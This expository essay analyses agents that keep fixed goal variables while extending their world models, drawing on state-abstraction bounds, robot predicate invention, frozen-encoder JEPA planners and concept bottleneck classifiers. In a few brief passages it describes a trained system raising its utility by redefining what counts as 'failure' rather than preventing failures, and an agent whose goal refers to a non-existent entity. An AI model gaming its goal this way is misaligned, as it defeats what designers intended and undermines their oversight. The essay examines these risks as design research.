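Variables can also be useful only in combination. Suppose the machine has two switches, each on half the time and independent of the other, and it fails with probability 0.4 if their settings differ and never if they match. An agent that sees only one switch still expects failure with probability 0.2 and never repairs. An agent that sees both repairs when they differ, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This recovers 36% of the gap to perfect foresight. An agent that tested one variable at a time and kept only those that reduced its losses would discard both switches.

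### The price of fixed beliefs

Suppose the machine has aged and now fails with probability 0.4, and the agent has no vibration reading. If a rule makes the agent keep its old belief of 0.2, it continues not to repair and loses 4.0. If the agent may correct its belief, it repairs every day and loses 3.0. The correction doesn't change what counts as a failure, so the extra loss of 1.0 comes from requiring the agent to preserve its beliefs as well as its definitions.

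A frozen agent may also correct its beliefs, so it too would lose 3.0. The agent bound to 0.2 therefore does worse than an agent that can't add variables. An agent with perfect foresight would now lose 1.2, so the bound agent's recovery is (3.0 − 4.0)/(3.0 − 1.2), or about −56%.

*Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference* (Kummerfeld and Danks, 2013) describes a case in which this mistake did great harm. Fishery scientists in Canada estimated the cod population by dividing the catch per unit of fishing effort by a fixed coefficient, the "catchability" of the fish. The estimates were good from 1962 to 1974. Then boats got better equipment, crews learned more about the area, and the shrinking population gathered in dense pockets that were easy to fish. The same catch now meant fewer fish in the sea, but the scientists didn't change the coefficient, so they greatly overestimated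 the population.

Two scientific surveys gave much lower numbers than the other estimates. The scientists weren't sure how to reconcile them, so they took an average, but it was still far too high. The government based its catch limits in the 1980s on the old model, and the fishery collapsed in 1992. Kummerfeld and Danks put the cod population at less than 1% of its original size. "The number of cod" meant the same thing throughout, and the error was in assuming a fixed relationship between that number and the catch.

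When a model stops working, one response is to re-estimate the relationships among its existing variables. This needs no new kinds of measurement, but older data have to count for less, and the model may fail again when conditions change. Another response is to add the missing variables, such as fishing technology. The enlarged model can hold both before and after the change, but someone has to work out which variables matter and collect data on them. An agent that preserves definitions can use either method, but one that must also preserve its old beliefs permanently can't use the first, even when it would be quicker and cheaper.

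Staying ready to correct oneself also has a drawback. Kummerfeld and Danks call a method diligent if its errors stay limited when the world changes. They argue that, within a wide class of statistical methods, no method can be both diligent and consistent. A consistent method is guaranteed to find the right model given unlimited data from a world that doesn't change. An agent that has to operate for a long time in changing conditions seems better off giving up consistency than diligence.

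### How large the gap can be

Researchers who study state abstraction approach the same gap from the opposite direction, starting with a detailed model and calculating how much an agent loses if it merges some of the states. They usually work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward t steps in the future count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Q*(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

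An abstraction is a function φ that maps each detailed state to an abstract state, so it has the same form as a projection map from new states to old ones. A frozen agent plans with the abstract states, and added variables could recover at most the performance it loses by not planning with the detailed ones.

Li, Walsh and Littman distinguished five conditions under which a model might merge two states. The table lists them from strictest to loosest, following the summary in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

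| The model merges two states only if they have | Is the best plan in the merged model always optimal? |
|---|---|
| The same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each merged state, for every action | Yes |
| The same value for every action under every policy | Yes |
| The same Q* for every action | Yes |
| The same best action, with the same value | Yes |
| The same best action | No |

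The strictest condition is bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that the name comes from the ability of two bisimilar processes to simulate each other, so an agent can do in one whatever it can do in the other.

The loosest condition fails because an agent also has to decide which states to go to. Suppose "wait" is the best action in two rooms, but waiting yields 10 in the first room and nothing in the second. A model that merges the rooms gives them the same value. If entering the second room earns a bonus of 1, an agent that plans with this model will go there. The merged model can still represent the optimal policy, which waits in both rooms, but the agent won't find that policy by planning with it.

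If a frozen model merges only states that meet one of the first four conditions, the gap is zero. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives the example of Upworld, a grid with N rows and M columns. The agent can move left, right or up, and receives a reward only at the top. Moving up is always best, so a model that records only the row has N states instead of N × M and still lets the agent act optimally. Adding a column variable to a frozen agent's row-only model would therefore not increase its reward.

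States are rarely exactly alike, so Abel and colleagues also prove bounds for approximate merging. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the model merges two states only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. The agent then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². The proof has three steps:

1. The merged model gets each Q* value wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. When the agent compares two actions, it may overrate the worse one and underrate the better one by this amount, so a single choice costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
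3. The agent can repeat such mistakes at every later step. Adding up the discounted costs multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

Abel and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their experiments, which makes the bound 800ε. The loss is then at most 8 when ε is 0.01. The largest total reward any agent could collect is 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.025.

The bound is much weaker if the model merges states because their rewards and transition probabilities are within ε of each other. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² becomes (1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of detailed states. For 100 states and γ = 0.95, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000013. So designers who know only that an old ontology is nearly accurate can't conclude from this result that the agent will lose little by keeping it.

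In experiments, merging states often did less harm than the bounds allow. Abel and colleagues report that raising ε reduced the number of states with no loss of value in a simple chain and almost none in a grid with mines. In a taxi task, the agent kept its full value up to an ε of about 0.025 and then lost it abruptly. They attribute the drop to the task's goal, because the agent gets no reward once the merged model lacks the information needed to deliver the passengers. In a randomly generated process with many nearly optimal policies, value declined gradually. The taxi result suggests that when an agent adds variables in such tasks, recovery could stay near zero until it adds the decisive variable and then jump.

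Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studied an agent that knows where each action leads but assigns a single expected cost to each group of states. Let e be the smallest error with which one cost per group can fit the true optimal costs. The agent's loss is at most 4γe/(1 − γ)², and Van Roy proves that it can come arbitrarily close to this limit.

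A simplified version of his example has two harmless states, A and B. From B, the agent can move to A and stay there for free, or remain in B and pay a fee every period. The example also has many costly states, which each cost 2 once and then lead to A, and many profitable states, which each yield 2 once and then lead to B. The agent's model groups A with the costly states and B with the profitable ones, and gives every state in a group equal weight.

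Each costly state leads to A, which belongs to the same group, so in the model the cost of 2 recurs every period. With γ = 0.95, the estimated total cost of being in A is almost 2/(1 − γ) = 40, and by the same reasoning the estimate for B is almost −40. The agent will therefore pay a fee of nearly 0.95 × 80 = 76 every period to avoid moving to A, although moving is free and no state has a true optimal cost above 2. Its total loss approaches 76/(1 − γ) = 1,520, which is the bound for e = 1.

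A variable that separated A and B from the other states would recover the whole loss. The agent could also recover it without a new variable if it weighted states by how often it visits them. It spends nearly all its time in A or B, so both groups would have an estimated cost near zero and the agent would move to A. Van Roy proves that this weighting generally improves the bound by a factor of 2/(1 − γ), or 40 here. However, suitable weights don't always exist, and he knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find them. An apparent fault in an agent's ontology can therefore be a fault in how the agent averages over the states it groups together, which is worth checking before adding variables.

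All these bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves bounds on differences in value that also cover problems without discounting.

Adding variables also increases the amount of data an agent needs. Ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations, so an agent with 1,000 observations has about one per combination. In *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) propose a statistical test for choosing the level of detail based on how much data the agent has. An extended agent may do worse than a frozen one at first if it relies on its new variables before it has enough data.

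### What no extension recovers

A projection map gives the same utility to all new states that count as the same old state. Suppose the failures without vibration come from a broken guard that can injure the machine's operator, and the designers would assign such a failure a cost of 200. The agent's goal has only one variable for failure, with a cost of 10. Even if the agent learns everything about the guard, it will still accept the 2% daily chance of that failure. By the designers' standard, it loses 0.9 + 0.02 × 200 = 4.9 a day, while repairing every day would cost 3. Its recovery is still 64% because the measure uses the agent's own utility function, so a high recovery is not evidence that the goal was adequate.

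Reasoning like that of Abel and colleagues gives a bound on this loss. Suppose the designers' reward for each step is between 0 and 1 and varies by at most δ among the new states that count as the same old state, and the agent gives all of those states the midpoint of their range. The agent then misjudges each step by at most δ/2, and the value of any policy by at most δ/(2(1 − γ)). Since it may overrate its own policy and underrate the best one, it loses at most δ/(1 − γ), a fraction δ of the largest possible total. If its predictions are accurate, it avoids the additional factor of 1/(1 − γ) that makes the earlier bounds so large. An extension can thus remove the errors caused by coarse predictions, but not those caused by coarse rewards.

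An extension also can't help if the goal variable refers to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. An agent whose goal is to store phlogiston could keep the variable after learning about oxygen, but no state in the new model would contain any. Every action would have the same utility, so even the best achievable agent would gain nothing, and the recovery would be undefined (0/0). If the agent still gave the old theory a probability of one in a million, that possibility would account for the whole difference in expected utility between its options. It would act as if phlogiston existed, much as AIXI-atomic acts for the sake of diamonds outside its imagined simulation.

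The new model may also be less compact than one built from scratch. Suppose an agent's goal refers to the position of Mars in the night sky. If every law it learns must relate positions in the sky directly to one another, it needs a complicated law to describe how Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. A model with the Earth and Mars orbiting the Sun is far simpler but uses different basic variables. The agent can use the simpler model if it also stores and runs a projection map that computes the position in the sky from the two orbits. The loss of compactness is therefore serious mainly for designs that require the old variables to appear in the laws themselves.

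### Which theory changes an extension permits

Whether a conservative extension can accommodate a new scientific theory depends on both the theory and the goal variable. The table shows, for some historical changes, whether an agent could adopt the new theory while permanently keeping its old beliefs about the variable, and whether it could do so while keeping the variable's definition.

| Change of theory | Goal variable | Can it keep its old beliefs? | Can it keep the definition? |
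|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism added to Newtonian mechanics | Position of a planet | Yes, where electric and magnetic forces make no difference | Yes |
| Van der Waals equation replaces the ideal gas law | Pressure of a dense gas | No | Yes |
| Relativity replaces Newtonian mechanics | Duration of a journey | No | Only after someone chooses a clock |
| Oxygen replaces phlogiston | Weight of a metal after burning | No | Yes |
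| Oxygen replaces phlogiston | Amount of phlogiston | No | Yes, but the amount is always zero |

A rule that permanently preserved beliefs would permit only the first change, while one that preserves definitions fails only where the old definition has no clear or useful counterpart.

Relativity is a harder case. Suppose a spacecraft travels at 60% of the speed of light and returns after 10 years by clocks on Earth, or 8 years by clocks on board. If the agent's goal was to complete the journey within 9 years, it has succeeded by the ship's clocks and failed by those on Earth. Either clock gives a workable projection map, but the old model doesn't determine which to use, as with the earlier goal of maximizing pleasure over time. There is a similar problem with what "mass" refers to after relativity.

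Zenker and Gärdenfors (2014), in *Communication, Rationality, and Conceptual Changes in Scientific Theories*, describe the move from Newtonian to relativistic mechanics as a "deep conceptual change". Masterton, Zenker and Gärdenfors (2017) give reasons to doubt that classical mechanics is closer to special relativity than to quantum mechanics. Designers could not tell whether a particular goal survives by ranking these changes by depth. For example, the temperature of a gas carries over to quantum mechanics fairly well, while the duration of a journey is ambiguous under relativity.

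The end of phlogiston seems to be the clearest case of a lost goal. According to Paul Thagard, a philosopher of science quoted in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, the phlogiston theory dominated chemistry in 1772, but most chemists had adopted Lavoisier's oxygen theory by 1789. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, nevertheless find substantial structural continuities between the two theories. For instance, both treat burning as an exchange between the burning material and its surroundings, with phlogiston leaving the material in the old theory and oxygen entering it in the new one. Designers could use this correspondence to give the phlogiston-storing agent a new goal, such as keeping fuel unburnt. That might be what they wanted all along, but they would be choosing a replacement goal that preserving the old definition would not have produced.

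A change of meaning can also go unnoticed when the structure of a conceptual system stays the same. Bozdag and De Benedetto's formal model of conceptual change represents eight of the nine degrees of change that Thagard distinguished. It leaves out "tree switching", in which the interpretation of a whole conceptual system changes. Such a change could alter what an agent's goal refers to while preserving every relation between its concepts.

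### Whether separate modules waste capability

A common objection to separating an agent's goal from its world model is that training them together is more efficient. A model trained for one goal can leave out every distinction that doesn't affect that goal, while a general model has to keep them all.

The theory of state abstraction supports part of this objection. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe a grid where each state has a location, a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter each have d possible values. The agent has to reach a goal, and it can waste effort by changing the colour or the counter. Changing the counter always costs the same, while changing the colour costs more for some colours than others. For d = 100, the number of states needed at each location depends on what the model has to preserve:

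| What the model preserves | Variables it needs besides location | States per location |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Colour and counter | 10,000 |
| The value of every action | Colour | 100 |
| The best action and its value | None | 1 |

A model fitted closely to the goal is thus 10,000 times smaller, and its plan is still optimal. The argument is stronger for an agent with a fixed goal than for most agents, because such an agent will never need the omitted distinctions for a different goal. Smaller models may also help agents generalize to problems of a different scale, as *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues.

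But an agent usually can't tell which distinctions it can omit until it has solved the problem. Walsh and colleagues admit that discovering the smaller models takes a "daunting" amount of time. They justify the effort by reusing the result. Their algorithm solves several sample problems, identifies the variables that mattered in any of them, and ignores the rest in new problems of the same kind. If the samples are few or the new problem is unusual, it may ignore a variable that the new problem needs. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* that abstraction discards information and can leave an agent unable to represent good policies. For years, fishing technology had little effect on estimates of the cod population, so there would have been no reason to include it in a model fitted to those years.

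Conservative extension doesn't require a general model either, because the agent can add only variables that are useful for its goal. The agent with the faulty machine can add vibration, which affects when it should make repairs, and ignore the machine's colour. The agent can also keep a detailed model for learning and derive a smaller one for each task. The unavoidable overhead is then the old goal variables and their map, which may be small compared with the rest of the model.

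The objection is stronger against a stricter separation, in which the designers train the world model without any information about the goal. Joint training could be much more efficient in that case, but it could also alter the goal variables. If training rewards the whole system for high utility, it can raise utility by changing how the system computes "failure" as well as by preventing failures. Holding the map fixed during training would prevent that change but still let the goal influence which new variables the agent learns. The calculations for small grids don't show how much efficiency a neural network would lose under this restriction, so the loss needs to be measured in working planning systems.

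## Planning systems with fixed goals and learned additions

Robotics has produced the closest working examples of the compromise between a frozen and a free world model. Some robots plan with symbols, and invent new ones around a few fixed symbols used to state the goal. Others predict the results of their actions in the feature space of a fixed neural network, and their goal is an image encoded by the same network. Researchers built these systems to plan faster or need less data, and built none to test whether fixing the goal makes an agent safer. There is therefore much more evidence about capability than about whether the goal kept its meaning.

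### Inventing predicates around a fixed goal

A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of particular objects, such as On(block 1, block 2). Each predicate has a classifier, a function that takes the exact positions and other features of the objects and returns true or false. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated robot only the predicates needed to state its goals and had it invent others to plan with. In the tower-building task, the robot started with On and OnTable, but had no predicate for holding a block or for a block having nothing on top of it.

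The classifiers of the goal predicates never change, so this is a definition-preserving extension. A plan is a solution only if these classifiers return true in its final state.

The robot plans at two levels:

1. It works out which predicates are true in the current state.
2. It searches for an abstract plan, a sequence of operators. An operator specifies which predicates must be true before an action and which ones the action changes.
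3. For each step, a neural network proposes details such as the exact grip. The robot simulates the step and checks that the predicates come out as the plan expected.
4. If it can't make a step work, it tries the next abstract plan.

With only the predicates On and OnTable, the robot plans to stack one block on another without first picking it up, and the plan fails in simulation. Adding a predicate that means "holding" rules out such plans. The robot then tries to pick up a block that has another on top until it adds "nothing above", and tries to hold two blocks at once until it adds "hand empty".

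The program finds these predicates by generating 200 candidates from a simple grammar, which can compare a feature with a number, negate a predicate, or apply it to all objects. To score a set of predicates, it estimates how long planning would take, using 50 to 200 demonstrations. It lists the abstract plans that the set allows for each demonstrated task and gives each plan an estimated probability of working,

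(1 − ε) · ε^|n − n\*|,

where n is the number of steps in the plan, n\* is the number in the demonstration, and ε is 0.00001. If a demonstration took six steps, a two-step plan gets a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, because a demonstrator who could have finished in two steps would probably have done so. The score is the expected search effort before the planner reaches a plan that works, with a small penalty for complex predicates. The program starts with the goal predicates, repeatedly adds the candidate that lowers the score most, and stops when no candidate lowers it.

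The table shows the percentage of new tasks that the robot solved within 10 seconds. The new tasks had more objects and harder goals than the demonstrations.

| Task | Goal predicates only | With invented predicates | With hand-designed predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks on targets | 39.6 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| Building towers | 3.2 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Painting and storing objects | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
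| Assembling parts with tools | 0.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 |

If the hand-designed predicates give the best achievable performance, predicate invention closed about 97% or more of the gap in every task. But the robot already had an exact simulator of its world, so it could predict what its actions would do. With only the goal predicates, it was limited by search time. The result therefore shows that added concepts can make planning feasible under a fixed goal, but it provides little evidence about agents that don't know how their world works.

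Prediction accuracy was a poor criterion for choosing which predicates to add. In the tower task, On, OnTable and "holding" were enough to predict the effects of every demonstrated action. A version of the program that selected predicates for prediction accuracy therefore stopped before adding the others that make planning fast.

In the task with targets, the program also invented the predicate "this block is not on any target" and made it a precondition for picking up a block. The precondition is false, because a block on a target is no harder to lift. It was still useful, because moving such a block served no purpose in that task, and ignoring plans that did so helped make planning over seven times faster than with the hand-designed predicates. If a later goal required moving a block from one target to another, the robot might find no plan. The error would limit what the robot could do,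 but would not change what counts as a block covering a target.

### Predicates that depend on vision

Silver and colleagues' robot needed demonstrations and could only invent predicates that it could compute from a list of object features. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) removed both restrictions. Its predicates are short Python programs that can query a vision-language model (a neural network trained on images and text) about the camera image. One program checks whether a jug is inside a coffee machine.

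The robot tries to solve its training tasks with the predicates it has and records which actions succeed. A vision-language model then proposes new predicates. It proposes preconditions by comparing states in which an action succeeded with states in which it failed, and effects by looking at images from before and after a successful action. It also combines existing predicates, for example to define "nothing on top" from On.

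At first the robot may have no successful plans to learn from, so the program scores a set of predicates by how well the resulting operators separate successful actions from failed ones, with smaller sets scoring better. Once the robot has enough successful plans, the program switches to Silver and colleagues' estimate of planning time. In one run of a coffee-making task, the robot began with 800 failed plans. After eight rounds, the program had kept 9 of 46 proposed predicates and the robot's plans no longer failed.

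| Task | Initial predicates, no learning | With invented predicates | With hand-designed predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets with blocks | 68.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Building towers | 1.3 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| Covering targets, some blocks too heavy | 36.7 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Making coffee | 0.0 | 65.3 | 99.3 |
| Balancing blocks to start a machine | 25.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

These are percentages of test tasks solved, averaged over five runs. Unlike Silver and colleagues' robot, this one had to learn what its actions do, so the results are more relevant to an agent that doesn't know part of its world. But the agent in the first column learned nothing, not even operators, so the gap overstates what the new predicates contributed. A fairer comparison is with a version that used the same learning method but only predicates based on listed object features. It solved 7.2% of the tower tasks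 and 20% of the balancing tasks, which suggests that the richer predicates accounted for much of the improvement on those tasks. In the coffee task, it solved 68%, slightly more than the full system.

The main weakness was the vision-language model's judgment. For the heavy blocks, it proposed sensible predicates for wood and metal but couldn't reliably tell which blocks they applied to, so the researchers marked weight by colour instead. The robot then learned that it can pick up black blocks, a rule that works only as long as colour corresponds to weight. In the coffee task, the model couldn't tell whether the jug was full, so the researchers supplied that predicate themselves. Both problems concerned predicates used for planning. If the robot had to use the same model to judge its goal predicate, whether the cup is full, the same kind of error would affect the goal.

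Later systems differ mainly in where new predicates come from. *ExoPredicator* (2025) gives a language model the robot's goal and prompts it for candidates. It keeps the subset that lets the planner find plans like the successful demonstrations with the least planning effort. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) also uses a language model during learning and then narrows down the candidates. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) distinguishes predicates evaluated on object features from those evaluated on images, and learns operators for both.

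*ExoPredicator* simplifies perception, so it doesn't show whether the robot could recognize its new concepts in a real camera image. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) addresses this weakness by splitting complex concepts into logical rules over simpler predicates that a vision-language model can judge more easily.

*Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) trains neural networks to serve as predicates instead of choosing predicates from a list of candidates. The robot can therefore invent concepts that no grammar or language model would have suggested, but the developers acknowledge that the physical meaning of these predicates is hard to interpret. This may be acceptable for an agent with a fixed goal, because its utility function never uses the invented predicates. However, it makes a law that connects an invented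 predicate to a goal predicate harder for designers to check.

### Goals given as images

The second group of systems has no symbols. A neural network called the encoder, trained beforehand on large collections of images or videos, turns each camera image into a list of numbers called features. The designers freeze the encoder, so later training doesn't change it, and train a second network, the predictor, to predict how the features change when the robot acts. The user specifies the goal as an image of the desired result.

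Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built an early system of this kind on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. They trained the predictor on recorded sequences of images and actions, with no rewards and no expert demonstrations. The robot then plans as follows:

1. The frozen encoder turns the current image and the goal image into features z₀ and z_g.
2. The planner draws many random action sequences.
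3. For each sequence, the predictor starts at z₀ and works out the final features ẑ_T one step at a time.
4. The planner scores the sequence by its squared distance from the goal, ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖².
5. It keeps the sequences with the smallest distances, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats.
6. The robot carries out the beginning of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

*PhiJEPA* (2026), which compares frozen encoders in a similar system, draws 300 sequences, keeps 30 and repeats this 30 times, so it scores 9,000 sequences for each plan.

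In this design, the utility function takes the encoder's features as input, and the distance formula defines the goal as much as the encoder does. *UniJEPA* (2026) adds up the distances at every step instead of using only the last one, so with the same goal image, its planner ranks plans higher if they get close to the goal early.

The predictor adds laws to the model, but it still outputs the old encoder's features. In that respect, these systems are closer to a frozen world model than Silver and colleagues' robot is. The predictor may form new concepts in its internal layers, but it can use them only to predict the old features. A difference that the encoder misses can't be part of the goal, and the predictor can't detect it in the camera images either.

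Zhou and colleagues tested each world model on 50 pairs of start and goal states in each of several simulated tasks. The table gives the success rates in percent. In the PushT task, the robot has to push a block into a given position.

| World model and encoder | Maze | Room with a wall | Reaching | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, frozen, features for each part of the image | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
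| Same predictor design, frozen DINO, one summary of the image | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Same predictor design, frozen R3M, one summary | 94 | 34 | 40 | 42 |
| Same predictor design, frozen ResNet, one summary | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| DreamerV3, encoder trained on the task data | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 |

The choice of frozen encoder made almost no difference in the maze but a very large difference in PushT. Zhou and colleagues think that a single summary of the whole image loses the spatial detail needed to handle objects. An agent that must keep its old variables permanently would be stuck with such a loss.

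The system's ability to generalize was more limited. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on four block shapes and tested it on new shapes, it succeeded only 34% of the time, though every alternative they tested did worse.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the same approach to real robots. Its action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans in the features of a video encoder. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories without training on the tasks. To pick up an object and move it, the system needed three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. It pursued these in turn for 4, 10 and 4 time steps, so people had in effect divided the plan into stages for it. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), planning in feature space took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a system that generates the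 predicted images.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, come closest to measuring how much capability an agent gains from knowledge added under a fixed goal. They trained predictors ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters on the same frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. The training data came from 12 kinds of robot and included 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Because they shared an encoder, all the predictors evaluated a given goal image in the same feature space.

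One simulated task was to push an object to a new position and then return the arm to where it started. The start and goal images differed only in the object's position, so moving the arm at first made the current image less like the goal image, and the planner had to look several steps ahead. Predictors began to succeed only when their training computation reached about 10²² operations, with no change to how the system represented the goal.

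On a real arm, with a single goal image, success also rose with the size of the predictor. The 4-billion-parameter model grasped the object in 60% of attempts, lifted it in 30%, and moved it to the right place in 21%. The 8-billion-parameter model achieved 67%, 50% and 27%. Zholus and colleagues also tested π₀.₅, a robot model that takes written instructions. It succeeded at pick-and-place in 53% of attempts but never at lifting, perhaps because the word "lift" was rare in its training data. The comparison is loose because the systems were trained differently, but it suggests that one advantage of giving a goal as an image is that the robot doesn't need to have learned the right word.

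The prediction error of these models seemed to be approaching a floor. The frozen encoder can't have been the only cause, because training the predictors to look further ahead lowered the estimated floor. The encoder still mattered. Zholus and colleagues first tried the older V-JEPA 2, found that performance did not improve predictably with scale, and switched to V-JEPA 2.1. Designers who want to preserve the meaning of an existing goal would not be free to choose whichever encoder gave the best results, as Zholus and colleagues were.

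### Freezing the encoder or training it

Training that changes the encoder can also change the goal, because the encoder produces both the predicted features and the features of the goal image. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder assigns the same features to every image. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) describes collapse as a known failure of training the encoder and predictor together without constraints. The training objective rewards accurate prediction, and constant features are perfectly predictable. Constant features also make the distance to every goal zero, so the planner would treat every goal as already achieved. Freezing the encoder prevents collapse during training because its weights don't change.

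Designers can also prevent collapse by adding a term to the training objective that keeps features varied. But *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that encoders trained this way can still leave out physical information that the planner needs. Also training the encoders to predict physical quantities improved planning, particularly when there was little data.

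Whether freezing helps depends on the task and the encoder. In Zhou and colleagues' results, freezing DINOv2 made little difference in the maze and the room with a wall. DINO-WM and DreamerV3 both succeeded at least 96% of the time there, and with only 50 attempts per task, they differed by one or two attempts. In PushT, freezing DINOv2 gave a 90% success rate, compared with 30% for DreamerV3. Freezing ResNet gave 12% in the room with a wall, where DreamerV3 reached 100%, and 6% in the reaching task, where DreamerV3 reached 64%.

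These comparisons don't isolate the effect of freezing. DreamerV3 differs from DINO-WM in its whole design, and it normally learns from rewards, which Zhou and colleagues withheld. Its encoder also started from scratch, while DINOv2 had already learned from a huge collection of images. That earlier training could account for the entire difference in PushT. To measure how much freezing alone hurts performance, researchers would have to take two copies of one pretrained encoder, freeze one, fine-tune the other (continue its training on the robot's data), and keep everything else the same. Even then, the fine-tuned copy would also encode the goal differently, so a higher success rate might only reflect a more convenient measure of distance to the goal, rather than better knowledge of the world. A third version could use the fine-tuned encoder for prediction and a learned map back to the frozen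 features for evaluation. This map would be the projection map of the earlier sections.

### Whether the fixed part kept its meaning

In Silver and colleagues' simulations, there was little doubt about what the goal predicates meant, because their classifiers were fixed functions of exact object features and nothing the robot learned could alter them. The experiments don't show what would happen if the robot met objects for which "on" is ambiguous, such as one block leaning against another.

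Success on tasks is weak evidence that the invented predicates are meaningful. *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?* (2026) points out that many different sets of symbols can perform almost equally well on the same task. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a more direct check, which compares a system's predicates with a list of the correct ones. It measures the share of task-relevant predicates, including those for achieving the goal, that the system has recovered correctly, and the share of the system's own predicates that are not on the list. Someone must write the list first, which is possible in a game or simulator but difficult for a new concept in the real world.

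A frozen encoder always gives the same image the same features, but a small distance between features doesn't necessarily mean that the user's goal is nearly achieved. The distance also counts the background, the lighting and the position of the arm in the goal image. Hu and colleagues give the example of moving an object, where success depends on its position and orientation but the planning cost may not reflect how close these are to the goal. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the frozen encoder divides an image into 256 patches with 1,280 features each. If a small object covers two patches, the other 254 can easily dominate the distance.

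Success rates partly test this, because in the simulated tasks they record where the block really ended up. But they combine errors in the goal with errors in prediction and search. Researchers could separate these by also recording the distance between the features of the final image and those of the goal image:

| | Small distance to the goal image | Large distance to the goal image |
|---|---|---|
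| Block in the right place | The plan succeeded | The features respond to something irrelevant, such as a shadow |
| Block in the wrong place | The features miss a difference that matters | Prediction or search failed |

An agent in the lower left cell has achieved its goal as its utility function defines it, but not as the user meant it. DINO-WM failed in 5 of its 50 PushT attempts, and the success rate alone doesn't show how many of those failures belong in that cell.

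*PhiJEPA* tests a related property by hiding parts of the camera image and measuring how well the robot plans, and whether the features of the partly hidden scene can still be used to find the right state. This matters for a fixed goal because covering an object changes its image but not its location.

*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes a failure whose cause remains unclear. A robot with a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder had to stack objects, and the researchers gave its predictor extra training to track the robot's hand. The error in reading the hand's position from the predicted features fell from 1.18 to 0.58 centimetres, but the success rate also fell, from 29.5% to 24.4% over 1,000 attempts. Because the features now contained better information, the researchers suspected the distance formula and tried two changes to it, one of which rescaled the features so that the most variable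 ones would not dominate. Neither change restored the original success rate.

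## Classifiers with fixed concepts and an unrestricted channel

Image classifiers provide more direct evidence than these robots do about what variables mean. Some image datasets label each picture with the concepts that apply to it as well as the correct answer, so researchers can check whether a variable in a network contains the concept it is named after and whether it contains anything else. Researchers have also given a network that predicts from named concepts a second, unnamed source of information, which is similar to adding variables to an agent while keeping its goal fixed.

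The basic design is the concept bottleneck model, which splits a classifier into two parts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept predictor g turns the image x into a score for each concept on a fixed list. A label predictor f computes the answer from those scores alone, so the answer is f(g(x)). For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is the severity of the arthritis. A radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can correct that score, and f recomputes the severity. The label predictor corresponds to a utility function whose only inputs are goal variables.

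Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In their bird task, the model identifies one of 200 species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | What each part learns from | Birds misidentified | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | g from concept labels, f from the true concepts | 24.0% | 0.435 |
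| Sequential | g from concept labels, then f from g's scores | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Both at once, from a weighted sum of concept and answer errors | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Unrestricted network | Answers only | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not raise the error on the x-rays, where radiologists use the listed concepts to assign the grade. It raised the error on the birds by more than six percentage points, and joint training removed over half of that increase. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can modify the model's version of the concepts to improve the answer. Modifying a goal variable in this way would change its meaning.

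### Adding the channel

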